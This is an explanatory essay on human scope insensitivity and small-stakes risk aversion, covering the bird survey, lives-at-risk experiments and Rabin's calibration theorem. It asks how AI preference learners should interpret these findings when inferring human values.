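# What preference learners should infer about AI objectives from human scope insensitivity

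## What scope insensitivity is and why it matters to a machine that learns values

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people place on a good or a harm to rise much less than in proportion to its size. In the best-known example, researchers in 1991 asked shoppers how much their households would pay each year to keep migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the plan would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by only a tenth.

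Economists first argued over such results because governments wanted to use surveys to put a price on pollution. The results now also matter for preference learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and use the result as their objective. Given answers like these, a preference learner could end up with very different objectives depending on whether it infers that people really do care only slightly more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, or that they care about every bird and failed to multiply.

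### The oil-pond survey

The figures come from a monograph by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon funded the work after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989 and the company expected damage claims based on such surveys. Exxon therefore stood to gain if the surveys looked unreliable, though Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass the test.

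Recruiters stopped shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls, and 1,205 people filled in a booklet. It described the ponds, where birds land because fresh water is scarce, and a proposed federal rule that would make owners cover them with wire netting. Oil companies would pass the cost on in higher prices. Respondents then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay per year. The booklet's three versions differed only in the number of birds and in their stated share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the Central Flyway, a north–south migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Someone who thought in percentages had little reason to distinguish between the two smaller plans.

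After dropping protest answers, extreme sums and replies without a number, the researchers had 855 answers. The median was $25 in all three groups, and the full distributions of answers did not differ significantly between any two groups. One of two regression models gave weakly significant evidence of a higher value for 200,000 birds.

A power law can measure how much the stated value depends on the number of birds. Suppose the value of saving N birds is cNᵃ, where c is a constant. If a = 1, value is proportional to the number of birds, and if a = 0, the number makes no difference. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 birds multiplies the value by 100ᵃ. In the survey that ratio was 88/80 = 1.1, so a = ln 1.1 / ln 100, or about 0.02. The answers varied a lot from person to person, and a rough 95 per cent interval for a runs from about −0.05 to 0.10, which is far below 1.

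Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, counted more than 30 tests on independent samples and argued that surveys do not typically produce a result like the bird survey's, in which people will not pay any more for more of a good. As Carson notes, a test of this kind does not specify how much more people ought to pay, so a survey can pass even if willingness to pay rises far less than proportionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) gives an example involving human lives, taken from a paper by Carson and Robert Mitchell. Raising the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, raised willingness to pay from $3.78 to $15.23. The exponent is about 0.22, ten times that of the bird survey but still far below the 1 that proportionality would require. This exponent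 matters more to a preference learner than whether a survey passes the test, so better surveys may get rid of the extreme case but leave most of the problem in place.

### Utility functions and the shapes that value can take

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

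Utility can grow with the number of lives saved in several ways. Under linear aggregation, each additional life adds the same value, so u(N) = cN. With diminishing marginal value, each additional unit adds less than the one before. Money is the usual example, since $1,000 means more to someone with nothing than to a millionaire. A bounded utility function has a ceiling or floor that no amount of the good or harm can pass. For instance, N/(N + 100) approaches 1 but never reaches it.

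Diminishing and bounded value are easy to confuse. A function that keeps rising towards a ceiling must eventually flatten, but many functions flatten without having a ceiling. The logarithm, for example, grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in N, so it rises more and more slowly, but it exceeds any given number if N is large enough. The power law with an exponent of 0.02 has no ceiling either, although doubling the value takes 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many birds.

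The table compares the survey's averages with three curves, each scaled to give $80 for 2,000 birds. The logarithmic curve rises by $4 for every tenfold increase in the number of birds. The bounded curve is $84 × N/(N + 100), where N is the number of birds.

| Birds saved | Survey average | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $800 | $84 | $84 |
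| 200,000 | $88 | $8,000 | $88 | $84 |
| 2 trillion | not asked | $80 billion | $116 | $84 |

Both flat curves lie within one standard error of every average in the survey. The answers are plainly not linear, but we can't tell from them which flat curve is right, because the two diverge only at numbers far beyond 200,000. Slow growth in survey answers therefore does not by itself show a ceiling.

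The shape of the utility function matters most when an agent has to gamble. If we treat the survey's dollars as utilities, with zero for saving no birds, then saving 2,000 birds for certain is worth 80, and a 90 per cent chance of saving 200,000 is worth 0.9 × 88 = 79.2. An agent that maximises expected utility on this scale takes the certain 2,000, which saves 178,000 fewer birds on average than the gamble. If its utility were linear in birds saved, it would take the gamble at any probability above 1 per cent. Treating dollars as utilities is a simplification, because dollars measure what a household would give up, and they track utility only if each dollar matters about equally to the household.

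### How a machine learns what people want

Nobody writes such a curve into a preference learner by hand. The system estimates it from what people do or say.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function scores outcomes and represents what the person wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well. To infer wants from behaviour, the inverse method needs a model of how wants turn into actions. A common model assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always, with the odds of a choice rising exponentially with its reward. Suppose donors give $80 to a fund that saves 2,000 birds and $88 to one that saves 200,000. If the model treats gifts as a fair guide to how much the donors care,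 the reward function that fits best will assign only slightly more reward to saving 200,000 birds than to saving 2,000.

Learning from human ratings, a method developers use to train chatbots, relies on judgements instead. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they think is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts these judgements and guides the chatbot's training. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model assigns.

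How much scope insensitivity gets into the scores depends on whether raters judge options separately or together. A rater who judges one rescue plan alone (separate evaluation) might give it 8 out of 10 whether it saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. A rater who sees both plans side by side (joint evaluation) will nearly always pick the one that saves more birds, but that choice doesn't show how much better it is. The bird survey used separate evaluation. Each respondent saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody turned down a chance to pay more for more birds. The flat curve appears only when one compares the groups.

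Both methods also need assumptions about which behaviour reflects a person's values and which is a mistake. Owain Evans, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an example in an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. Someone promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thought it was difficult or even impossible in general to tell the two apart. A formal result similarly shows that without some assumption about what counts as an error, any behaviour is compatible with any preferences.

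### What the flat answers might mean

Taken at face value, the answers suggest that people want to save some birds, but that once a fairly small number are safe, saving thousands more adds little. *The scope trials* (Amiran and Hagen, 2010) shows mathematically that if otherwise standard economic utility functions are bounded in some direction, sensitivity to scope can be arbitrarily small. A failed scope test therefore doesn't prove that respondents were irrational. An AI that took the answers at face value would also place little value on saving thousands more birds.

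The proof shows that such preferences are possible, but it doesn't make this curve plausible. The bounded curve in the table is halfway to its ceiling at 100 birds, so someone with that utility function would care as much about the first 100 birds as about the rest of the 8.5 million on the flyway combined. A bounded curve with a much higher ceiling could also fit the averages, but any curve that fits them, bounded or not, must put far more value on the first 2,000 birds than on the next 198,000. Perhaps some people do value birds this way, but it is an odd preference.

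Yudkowsky treats the answers as an error. In his account, people picture a single oil-soaked bird and name a sum that matches their distress, without considering the number of birds. An AI that adopted this reading would correct the answers, most naturally by valuing every bird equally (linear aggregation). But that correction needs further support, because showing that people neglect the number does not show what they would say if they considered it. Someone who did consider it might still find that the 200,000th bird matters less than the first.

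The flat answers may also reflect both a real preference that diminishes with number and an error that flattens it further. If value grew with the square root of the number of birds, a person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should pay $800 to save 200,000, which is about nine times what people said they would pay and a tenth of what linear aggregation requires. A learner would need to know how much of the flatness reflects the real preference, but the answers show only the combined effect.

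Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, doubt that people have a settled preference here to recover, even a distorted one. They argue that a dollar answer expresses an attitude, a degree of liking or concern, on a dollar scale. They cite a study in which people evaluated 37 public issues. The ranking by willingness to pay was close to the ranking by rated importance (a rank correlation of 0.76) and closer still to the ranking by the satisfaction people expected from contributing (0.84). If this account is right, $88 doesn't estimate what 200,000 birds are worth to people, because people had no such figure in mind. A preference learner could still fit a curve to the answers, but the curve would depend more on how the researchers asked the question than on what the respondents wanted.

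Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The first is what people value now, leaving aside slips of attention and arithmetic. The second is what they would endorse after learning the facts, noticing how close $80 and $88 are, and thinking it over. A bird lover might find the flat curve embarrassing and want to correct it, or might decide that birds should get $80 a year from the household budget, however many there are. The third is what an AI should act on. An AI may act for many people who disagree, at scales none of them has ever thought about, without knowing which reading of their answers is correct. The same person could pay $80 with a clear conscience and still object if an AI in charge of the ponds gave up a 90 per cent chance of saving 200,000 birds to save 2,000 for certain.

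## What could explain people's flat valuations of lives

Whether a preference learner should keep a flat curve depends on why it is flat. People may care less about each additional life, but they may also have given what they could afford, or answered a different question from the one the researchers meant. There are six main explanations, and most are compatible, so several could apply to the same survey.

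### Six explanations and what a learner should infer from each

The simplest explanation is that people's answers reflect their actual concern, which levels off as the number of lives grows. If so, researchers should find the same curve however they ask.

Economists often point instead to warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving. They write a donor's utility as u(x, G, g), where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total amount of the good that everybody's gifts provide, and g is her own gift. If she cared only about x and G, she would respond to a one-dollar tax spent on the same cause by giving one dollar less, which would leave x and G unchanged. In practice gifts fall by much less, which suggests that people also care about g. Writing an $80 cheque may feel equally good however many birds it saves. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*,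 complains of confusion about the term in the survey literature. Here it means only the value of g to the giver.

Yudkowsky suggests that people picture a single victim, and that their distress at this image determines how much they would pay. Some psychologists go further and argue that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion collapse. In their view, one child in need moves people more than eight do.

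People may also consider the share of a problem that a plan would solve. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, note that the same aid to a famine-struck country can look like saving 1,000 people or like solving a tiny part of world hunger.

Limited budgets could also explain flat valuations. A household that sets aside $100 a year for charity can't offer $8,000, however much it values birds. Some respondents may also take the question to mean "do you support this cause?" and name the sum they usually give to causes they like about as much. Kahneman and colleagues' view that dollar answers express attitudes is a version of this explanation.

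| Explanation | What it predicts | What a learner should infer if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value levels off | The same curve in separate and joint evaluation; little extra money for more birds once the first 2,000 are safe | The curve is a preference, so keep it |
| Warm glow | Flat answers about a person's own gifts, steeper ones about spending other people's money | The person values giving; the curve is a poor guide to how much they value the result |
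| One imagined victim | Flat answers wherever the number is hard to picture; one victim may raise as much as many | The sum reflects concern for roughly one victim, and the true curve is probably steeper by an unknown amount |
| Proportion saved | Saving 1,500 people out of 3,000 beats saving 1,500 out of 75,000 | People may care about finishing the job, or may be using the share as a stand-in for the number |
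| Charity budget | Answers flatten near the limit and rise when the budget does | The limit belongs to the person's finances and should not become a ceiling on value |
| "Do you support this cause?" | Big differences between causes, hardly any between sizes of the same cause | Use the answers to rank causes and look elsewhere for scale |

Warm glow is a difficult case because enjoying giving is a real preference, not a mistake. But donors don't get that feeling when an AI covers the ponds with nets itself, so a learner that copied the flat curve into its valuation of birds would be confusing how much donors enjoy giving with how much they value birds.

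### Lives saved and lives at risk

The best-known experiments on human lives keep the number saved fixed and change the number in danger. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) named the effect it found psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how sensation grows with the strength of a stimulus. In some studies, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright, so perceived brightness grows with the square root of intensity. If the badness of a disaster grew with its death toll in the same way, cutting the toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would reduce the badness by √2,000 − √1,000, or 13.1 units, while cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000 would reduce it by only 1.6. Both cuts save 1,000 people, so a preference that merely levelled off in the number of lives saved would not produce this gap.

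Some of the numbing may come from how people perceive numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the perceived size of a war grew with its death toll to the power of 0.32, so a hundred times as many deaths felt only about four times as large. When the experimenters gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. The change of units seems unlikely to have altered how much people valued the lives lost.

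In their first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being an official of a small developing country, comparing programmes of about equal cost. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera by supplying clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a roads programme and a jobs programme at home, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 to 6. They rated the small camp's programme slightly higher, at an average of 0.45, against −0.20 for the large camp's.

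In the next experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated it 6.46 out of 8 when it went to a small camp and 4.54 when it went to a large one, and they chose to send it in 93 per cent of the small-camp cases and 59 per cent of the large-camp cases. The experiment also varied how much of the camp's need other donors were already meeting, which helps to separate two explanations. If people valued a rescue by how far it cut the remaining deaths, on something like the square-root curve, a plane sent to the large camp would be worth about four times as much when other aid was plentiful as when it was scarce. Ratings rose only from 5.27 to 5.73 when other aid was plentiful, and the rise was no bigger in large camps. The plane always met 45 per cent of the total need in a small camp and 2 per cent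 in a large one, so the students seem to have judged mainly by that proportion.

The students' ratings could be defensible if they thought scarce water might set off a riot in a huge camp, or crowding might reinfect the people the water had saved. A learner should not mistake such beliefs about what works for values. But few students had them in mind. In the first experiment, only one mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to favour the large camp.

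In a third experiment, the researchers asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. Sixty-five per cent required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000, which imply a value per life of about $1,100 for the smallest disease and $100 for the largest. It seems unlikely that the students valued a life at so little. They may have been judging how good a treatment ought to be, since saving 9,000 out of 15,000 people is a respectable cure rate. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of just 100 lives.

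In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments in five data collections, with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The effect size in the table, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in answers that camp size explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the design.

| Experiment | Camp that people favoured | Partial eta squared | 90% interval |
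| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camps against roads and jobs, original | Small | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Replication 1a | Large | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Replication 1b | Large | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Replication 1c | Large | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Water plane, original | Small | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Replication 2a | Small | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Replication 2b | Small | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |

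The water-plane result replicated twice, but the comparison with roads and jobs showed the opposite effect all three times. Ziano and colleagues call this sensitization and suggest that how people compare options, or the priority they give their own country, might explain it. The reversal is evidence against numbing as a general law of perception, which should affect both experiments in the same direction. It is also a problem for a learner that interprets the water-plane ratings as a preference for high proportions, because a preference that reverses when a road-building programme enters the comparison is not a good candidate for an AI's objective.

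### Judging options side by side

A number of lives is hard to judge on its own. Nearly everyone agrees that treating more patients is better, but most people can't say whether treating 3 is a lot for a given sum until they see what else the money could do. A percentage is easier to judge, because 100 per cent is obviously good and 2 per cent obviously isn't. If this is why valuations are flat, they should rise more steeply with the number of lives when people see two numbers together, and they often do. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, cites an experiment in which willingness to donate was no higher for 200 polar bears than for 100 when each person saw one number, but almost twice as high when people saw both.

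The second part of the grant experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues provides similar evidence. The same students ranked three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people who died each year from a disease, the second 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. A majority now ranked them by lives saved, and only about 16 per cent ranked them by proportion.

People also seem to lose their preference for one victim over many when they compare appeals. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments with 1,348 people, in which those who judged appeals side by side helped more when more people were in need.

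Erlandsson's own experiments show how much people still care about proportion when they compare projects side by side. When different people rated each medical project from 0 to 100, one that would treat 6 out of 6 patients scored 79, and one that would treat 6 out of 100 scored 44. When the same people saw both projects, the scores were 80 and 57, and 84 per cent of those who had to pick one chose to treat 6 out of 6. So people do use the proportion when both projects treat the same number of patients. Erlandsson then set 4 out of 4 patients against 6 out of 100, so that choosing the higher proportion meant saving fewer lives. The smaller project still got higher ratings side by side (80 against 63), but people divided money between the two almost evenly, and 46 per cent chose the smaller one. In a second study, with 4 out of 5 patients against 6 out of 100, 38 per cent chose the smaller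 project. Neither share differs significantly from an even split.

A learner could use these choices to estimate roughly how much people value the proportion of lives saved. Most people prefer the higher proportion when the number saved is equal, but about half or more will not give up two lives in six for it. The ratings taken one project at a time suggest a far stronger preference. Some of the preference that remains may reflect a legitimate concern. In another article called *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) point out that maximising the proportion saved can make sense when a whole group's survival is at stake.

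But seeing both numbers doesn't always help. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 participants graphs of three ways to distribute food aid, and most preferred the one in which aid rose in a straight line with the number of hungry people. Yet most then chose to feed 102 of 115 starving people rather than 105 of 247. The sample was tiny and a difference of three lives is easy to overlook, but the rule most participants had just endorsed favours feeding the 105.

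Joint evaluation can also mislead, because people who see 100 bears next to 200 may guess that the researcher expects them to double their payment, or may want to look consistent. The polar bear result is therefore decent evidence that people care about saving more than 100 bears, but much weaker evidence that they would pay proportionally more for 200,000.

### Whose money is it?

According to both the warm-glow and charity-budget explanations, valuations are flat because people are giving their own money. If so, valuations should rise more steeply with the number of lives when people spend someone else's money. But the students in the refugee experiments were imagining decisions for governments, and they still favoured the small camps.

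Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) tested this more directly in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. They asked 25 people to imagine being a UK government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 flood-protection projects, which would save anywhere from one person to almost 11,000. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, £721 per person to save 32 people, and £7.04 per person to save 10,812. The total rose from about £13,000 to £23,000 to £76,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19 over the whole range. That is close to the 0.22 from the drinking-water survey, although these participants were not spending their own money.

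The £100,000 limit can't explain much of this, because the exponent was even lower between 1 and 32 lives, about 0.16, and only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum for any of the small home projects. Participants may also have been partly guessing what a flood project costs, and a project that protects 32 people need not cost 32 times as much as one that protects one person. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler call for larger samples before anyone relies on the result.

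In an older paper, *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments and also found results generally inconsistent with budget limits, as well as with warm glow and the idea that people see the task as making a contribution. They concluded that people find the type of good more prominent than the quantity, so someone who hears "save birds" reacts to that and hardly uses the number.

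Still, asking for a donation does seem to make answers flatter. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier and colleagues (2023) studied unit asking, in which people say what they would give to help one person and then what they would give to help the whole group. They also tested a new version that raised the number of people step by step. Across four donation studies with 2,045 people, the technique brought in more money, but the sums did not grow with the size of the group. In a fifth study, with 537 people, which used a contingent valuation design instead of a request for donations, the sums did grow, whichever way the researchers asked. This contrast is consistent with warm glow, a charity budget and people taking the question as a request for support, but it can't distinguish between them. For a preference learner, donation records are probably among the worst data for inferring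 how much a larger number matters.

Unit asking can even backfire. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which 3,442 people took the role of policymakers. Asking about a single person first raised their motivation to help a group only when that person was a member of the group. It lowered their motivation when the person and the group belonged to different aid projects. Because its effect depends on such conditions, unit asking is not a dependable way to uncover a settled value.

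### Picturing one victim

Evidence for full compassion collapse has weakened. A well-known 2011 experiment reported that people who expected a request for money felt more compassion for one child from Darfur than for eight. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports a replication with 1,177 people, about ten times the original sample. Participants felt more compassion for the eight children, whether or not they expected a request, though the effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.02). Their hypothetical donations did not differ significantly between one child and eight. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference in effectiveness between charitable appeals about one victim and those about many.

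Some replications find that people do respond to the number of children in need. In the original unit-asking experiment, people gave about as much for one child (roughly $15) as for 20 (roughly $18). When the research-methods blog Data Colada repeated the experiment, donors gave significantly more for 20, both in an exact replication and in a close variant.

The milder version of the explanation, in which feeling rises with the number of victims but far too slowly, has better support. The 2022 result fits it well, since eight children drew somewhat more compassion than one, but far less than eight times as much. But when Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler scanned their participants' brains while they read 200 headlines about people in danger, no brain region responded more strongly as the number at risk in Britain rose, and many responded less. Yet the same people allocated more money to larger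 groups. If the brain responses are a fair measure of feeling, something else must have increased the amounts, perhaps a deliberate attempt to take the number into account.

Donations can also reflect how donors feel about themselves as well as how they feel about the victims. *Pseudoinefficacy* argues that donors get less warm glow from helping some children when they feel bad about others they can't help. If so, donors would give less per victim in a large disaster because helping feels less good, even if they value every victim equally.

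### The objection that no respondent was inconsistent

Each person in the bird survey was asked about only one number of birds, so a defender could reply that nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds might well have offered $8,000 for 200,000.

That is true of any one respondent, but it can't be true of most of them. If the booklets were assigned at random, the people who read about 2,000 birds would, on average, have answered much like the 200,000-bird group had they read that group's booklet. The difference between the group averages therefore estimates how much the average person's answer would change with the number of birds. That difference was $8, but it would have been about $7,920 if everyone had valued birds in proportion to their number.

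The average person's curve is flat, but that alone doesn't make it inconsistent. To show inconsistency, researchers need the same people to answer in two ways that no single preference could produce. The grant experiment comes closest, because the size of the disease swayed most students when they judged one treatment at a time, but not when they ranked all three together. In the camp experiment, 22 students said that saving 4,500 lives was no better in one camp than in the other. Their ratings against roads and jobs still leaned towards the small camp, though with so few people the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

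A learner that treats every answer as equally good evidence will average such contradictory answers. The contradictions show that at least one way of asking mismeasures what people want, but not which one.

### How much sensitivity a survey should show

Environmental economists have argued about a related problem since the Exxon Valdez case. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said that a trustworthy survey should respond adequately to scope, but it didn't define "adequately". Many researchers took this to mean that people should offer significantly more for more of a good, the kind of test Carson counted. Some panel members later objected that they had meant a plausible response, not just a statistically detectable one. With a large enough sample, even a rise from $80 to $88 would be detectable.

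Defenders of these surveys can fairly reply that judging what size of response to scope is plausible requires assuming something about what people ought to value. Amiran and Hagen's proof leaves room for very small responses, so critics who reject a survey because its valuations are too flat may be objecting only to the respondents' unusual tastes.

What economists call an adding-up test avoids this difficulty because it works whether value is linear, diminishing or bounded. What people would pay for a whole plan should equal what they would pay for one part, plus what they would pay for the rest once that part is in place and they have paid for it. If concern for the birds in the oil-pond survey levels off, a new group that has already paid $80 to protect the first 2,000 should offer only about $8 to protect the other 198,000.

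The survey included no such group. If it had, an answer near $8 would have been good evidence for a real preference that levels off. An answer near $80 would have ruled that explanation out, because the parts would then add up to far more than the whole. But a learner could not have chosen among the other explanations from that answer alone, since warm glow, picturing a single bird, and taking the question as a request for support would all tend to produce another $80.

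## Money: which part of its diminishing value is a real preference

The diminishing value people place on money is usually a real preference rather than a mistake. People meet their most urgent needs first, so when someone spends money on their own consumption, the first $1,000 buys food and a much later $1,000 buys a nicer sofa. A preference learner that corrected for this by valuing every dollar equally would stake its user's rent on any gamble with a slightly positive expected return.

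But diminishing value explains only part of the caution people show with money. Many people turn down a coin toss in which they would lose $100 or gain $110. Suppose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, so that each 1 per cent rise in wealth adds the same utility. Someone who owns w dollars refuses this bet only if (w − 100)(w + 110) < w², which means w is below $1,100. Someone with $50,000 should accept it, and should even risk $1,000 on a coin toss to gain $1,021.

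### Rabin's calibration theorem

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) shows that if diminishing value alone explained such refusals, a person's utility function would have to be strange. Someone who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth would also have to refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum at all.

Let u(w) be the utility of owning w dollars in total, and u′(w) the marginal utility, or the value of one more dollar. The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility, that more money is always better, and that marginal utility never rises with wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short version:

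1. Refusing the bet means that the gain is worth no more than the loss, so u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).
2. Dollars are worth less the richer the person is. The 110 dollars gained are therefore worth at least 110u′(w + 110), and the 100 dollars lost are worth at most 100u′(w − 100).
3. Together these give u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11)u′(w − 100). The two wealth levels are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls to 10/11 of its value, or lower, with every $210.
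4. The next $210 is worth at most 210u′(w), the $210 after that at most 10/11 as much, and so on. Since 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11, no gain of any size can be worth more than 210 × 11 × u′(w), or 2,310u′(w).

At this rate, a person who became $21,000 richer would value another dollar less than 1/13,000 as much as before. In the other direction, each further $210 lost reduces utility by at least 11/10 as much as the previous $210. Losing $1,680, or eight such steps, therefore reduces utility by at least 2,401u′(w), which is more than any gain can add.

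A more precise calculation lowers the loss to Rabin's $1,000. Let r be the utility the person would lose by losing $100. Because they refuse the bet, the next $110 is worth at most r. They would refuse again after winning it, so the $110 after that is worth no more than the last $100 they won, which is worth at most 10/11 as much as the first $110. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most 11r. The first two $100 losses each reduce utility by at least r. The person would still refuse the bet when poorer, so the next two each reduce it by at least 1.1r, the two after that by at least 1.21r, and so on. Losing $1,000 therefore reduces utility by at least 12.2r, which is more than the 11r limit on gains.

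In a companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), Rabin lists similar results for other bets:

| Even bet the person refuses at every level of wealth | Loss at which they must refuse an even bet, whatever the gain |
| --- | --- |
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | $10,000 |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | $2,000 |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $1,000 |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | $20,000 |
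| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,250 | $6,000 |

A learner that treated the refusals of small bets as real preferences would infer that the person's utility has an upper limit and is already close to it. It would infer that a trillion dollars is worth at most 11 times as much to them as the last $100 they own. If it managed their savings, it would turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 million, which almost anyone with savings would want it to accept. The limit follows from assuming that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, including levels at which nobody has watched them choose. In the bird survey, the averages could not show whether the curve had a limit.

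### Other reasons to refuse a small bet

The leading rival explanation is loss aversion: people judge outcomes against what they have now and give losses more weight than equal gains. If losses count 1.25 times as much, losing $100 is as bad as gaining $125 is good, so the person refuses the bet even if every dollar gained is worth the same. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports factors between 1.25 and 1.45, with little difference between low and high stakes. Someone with a factor of 1.25 would risk $1,000 for any gain above $1,250, so loss aversion can explain why people refuse the small bet without any ceiling.

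People also tend to judge bets one at a time. Rabin discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200. A hundred such bets gain $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and Rabin thinks virtually everybody would want them. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, retested whether loss aversion combined with judging risks in isolation makes people take less risk. They used far larger samples than most earlier studies and found the effect in every condition. If someone refuses a bet because of this combination, an AI managing their money might do better to show them their losses less often than to put a lower value on large gains.

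Some people may refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to the value of money. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, works through an example like Rabin's. One commenter replied that a stranger who offers $110 against $100 probably knows something about the coin. The commenter would happily take the bet if a trustworthy website generated the toss. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that people could be cautious because they perceive the sums involved imprecisely.

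People may also dislike risk itself. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, write the utility of money as u(m) = g(f(m)), where f is the value of money when nothing is at risk and g is the person's attitude to risk. Under their assumptions, g is either a straight line or an exponential curve, (1 − e^(−αx))/α. A positive α means that the person dislikes risk, and it gives the curve a ceiling at 1/α. If such a person valued every dollar equally, a learner that mistook u for f would wrongly infer that the value they place on money is bounded. To refuse the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth, they would need an α of about 0.0009, which caps the apparent value of any gain at about $1,100.

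### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

Rabin's critics doubt that people would keep refusing the small bet as they got richer. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, tested this with 590 students, who made 28 choices each. The researchers repeated the same possible gains and losses with different certain amounts. For example, one choice was between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25, and another was between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell from 0.68 when the certain amount was $15 to 0.33 when it was $135.

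This result counts against Rabin's premise, but it is also hard to explain if people judge bets by their total wealth. An extra $120 is small compared with everything a student owns and will earn, so it should hardly change the value of a dollar. The students may instead have compared the possible loss with the sum in front of them, and $8 is more than half of $15 but a small part of $135.

Refusal is also less common than the thought experiment suggests. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people an even bet to win $10 or lose $12, which loses money on average. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60 per cent accepted it, compared with 28 per cent of 437 students. Yet only 39 per cent of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90. So at least a fifth of them accepted the losing bet and turned down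 the favourable one. It is hard to see how a plausible utility function over total wealth could produce both choices.

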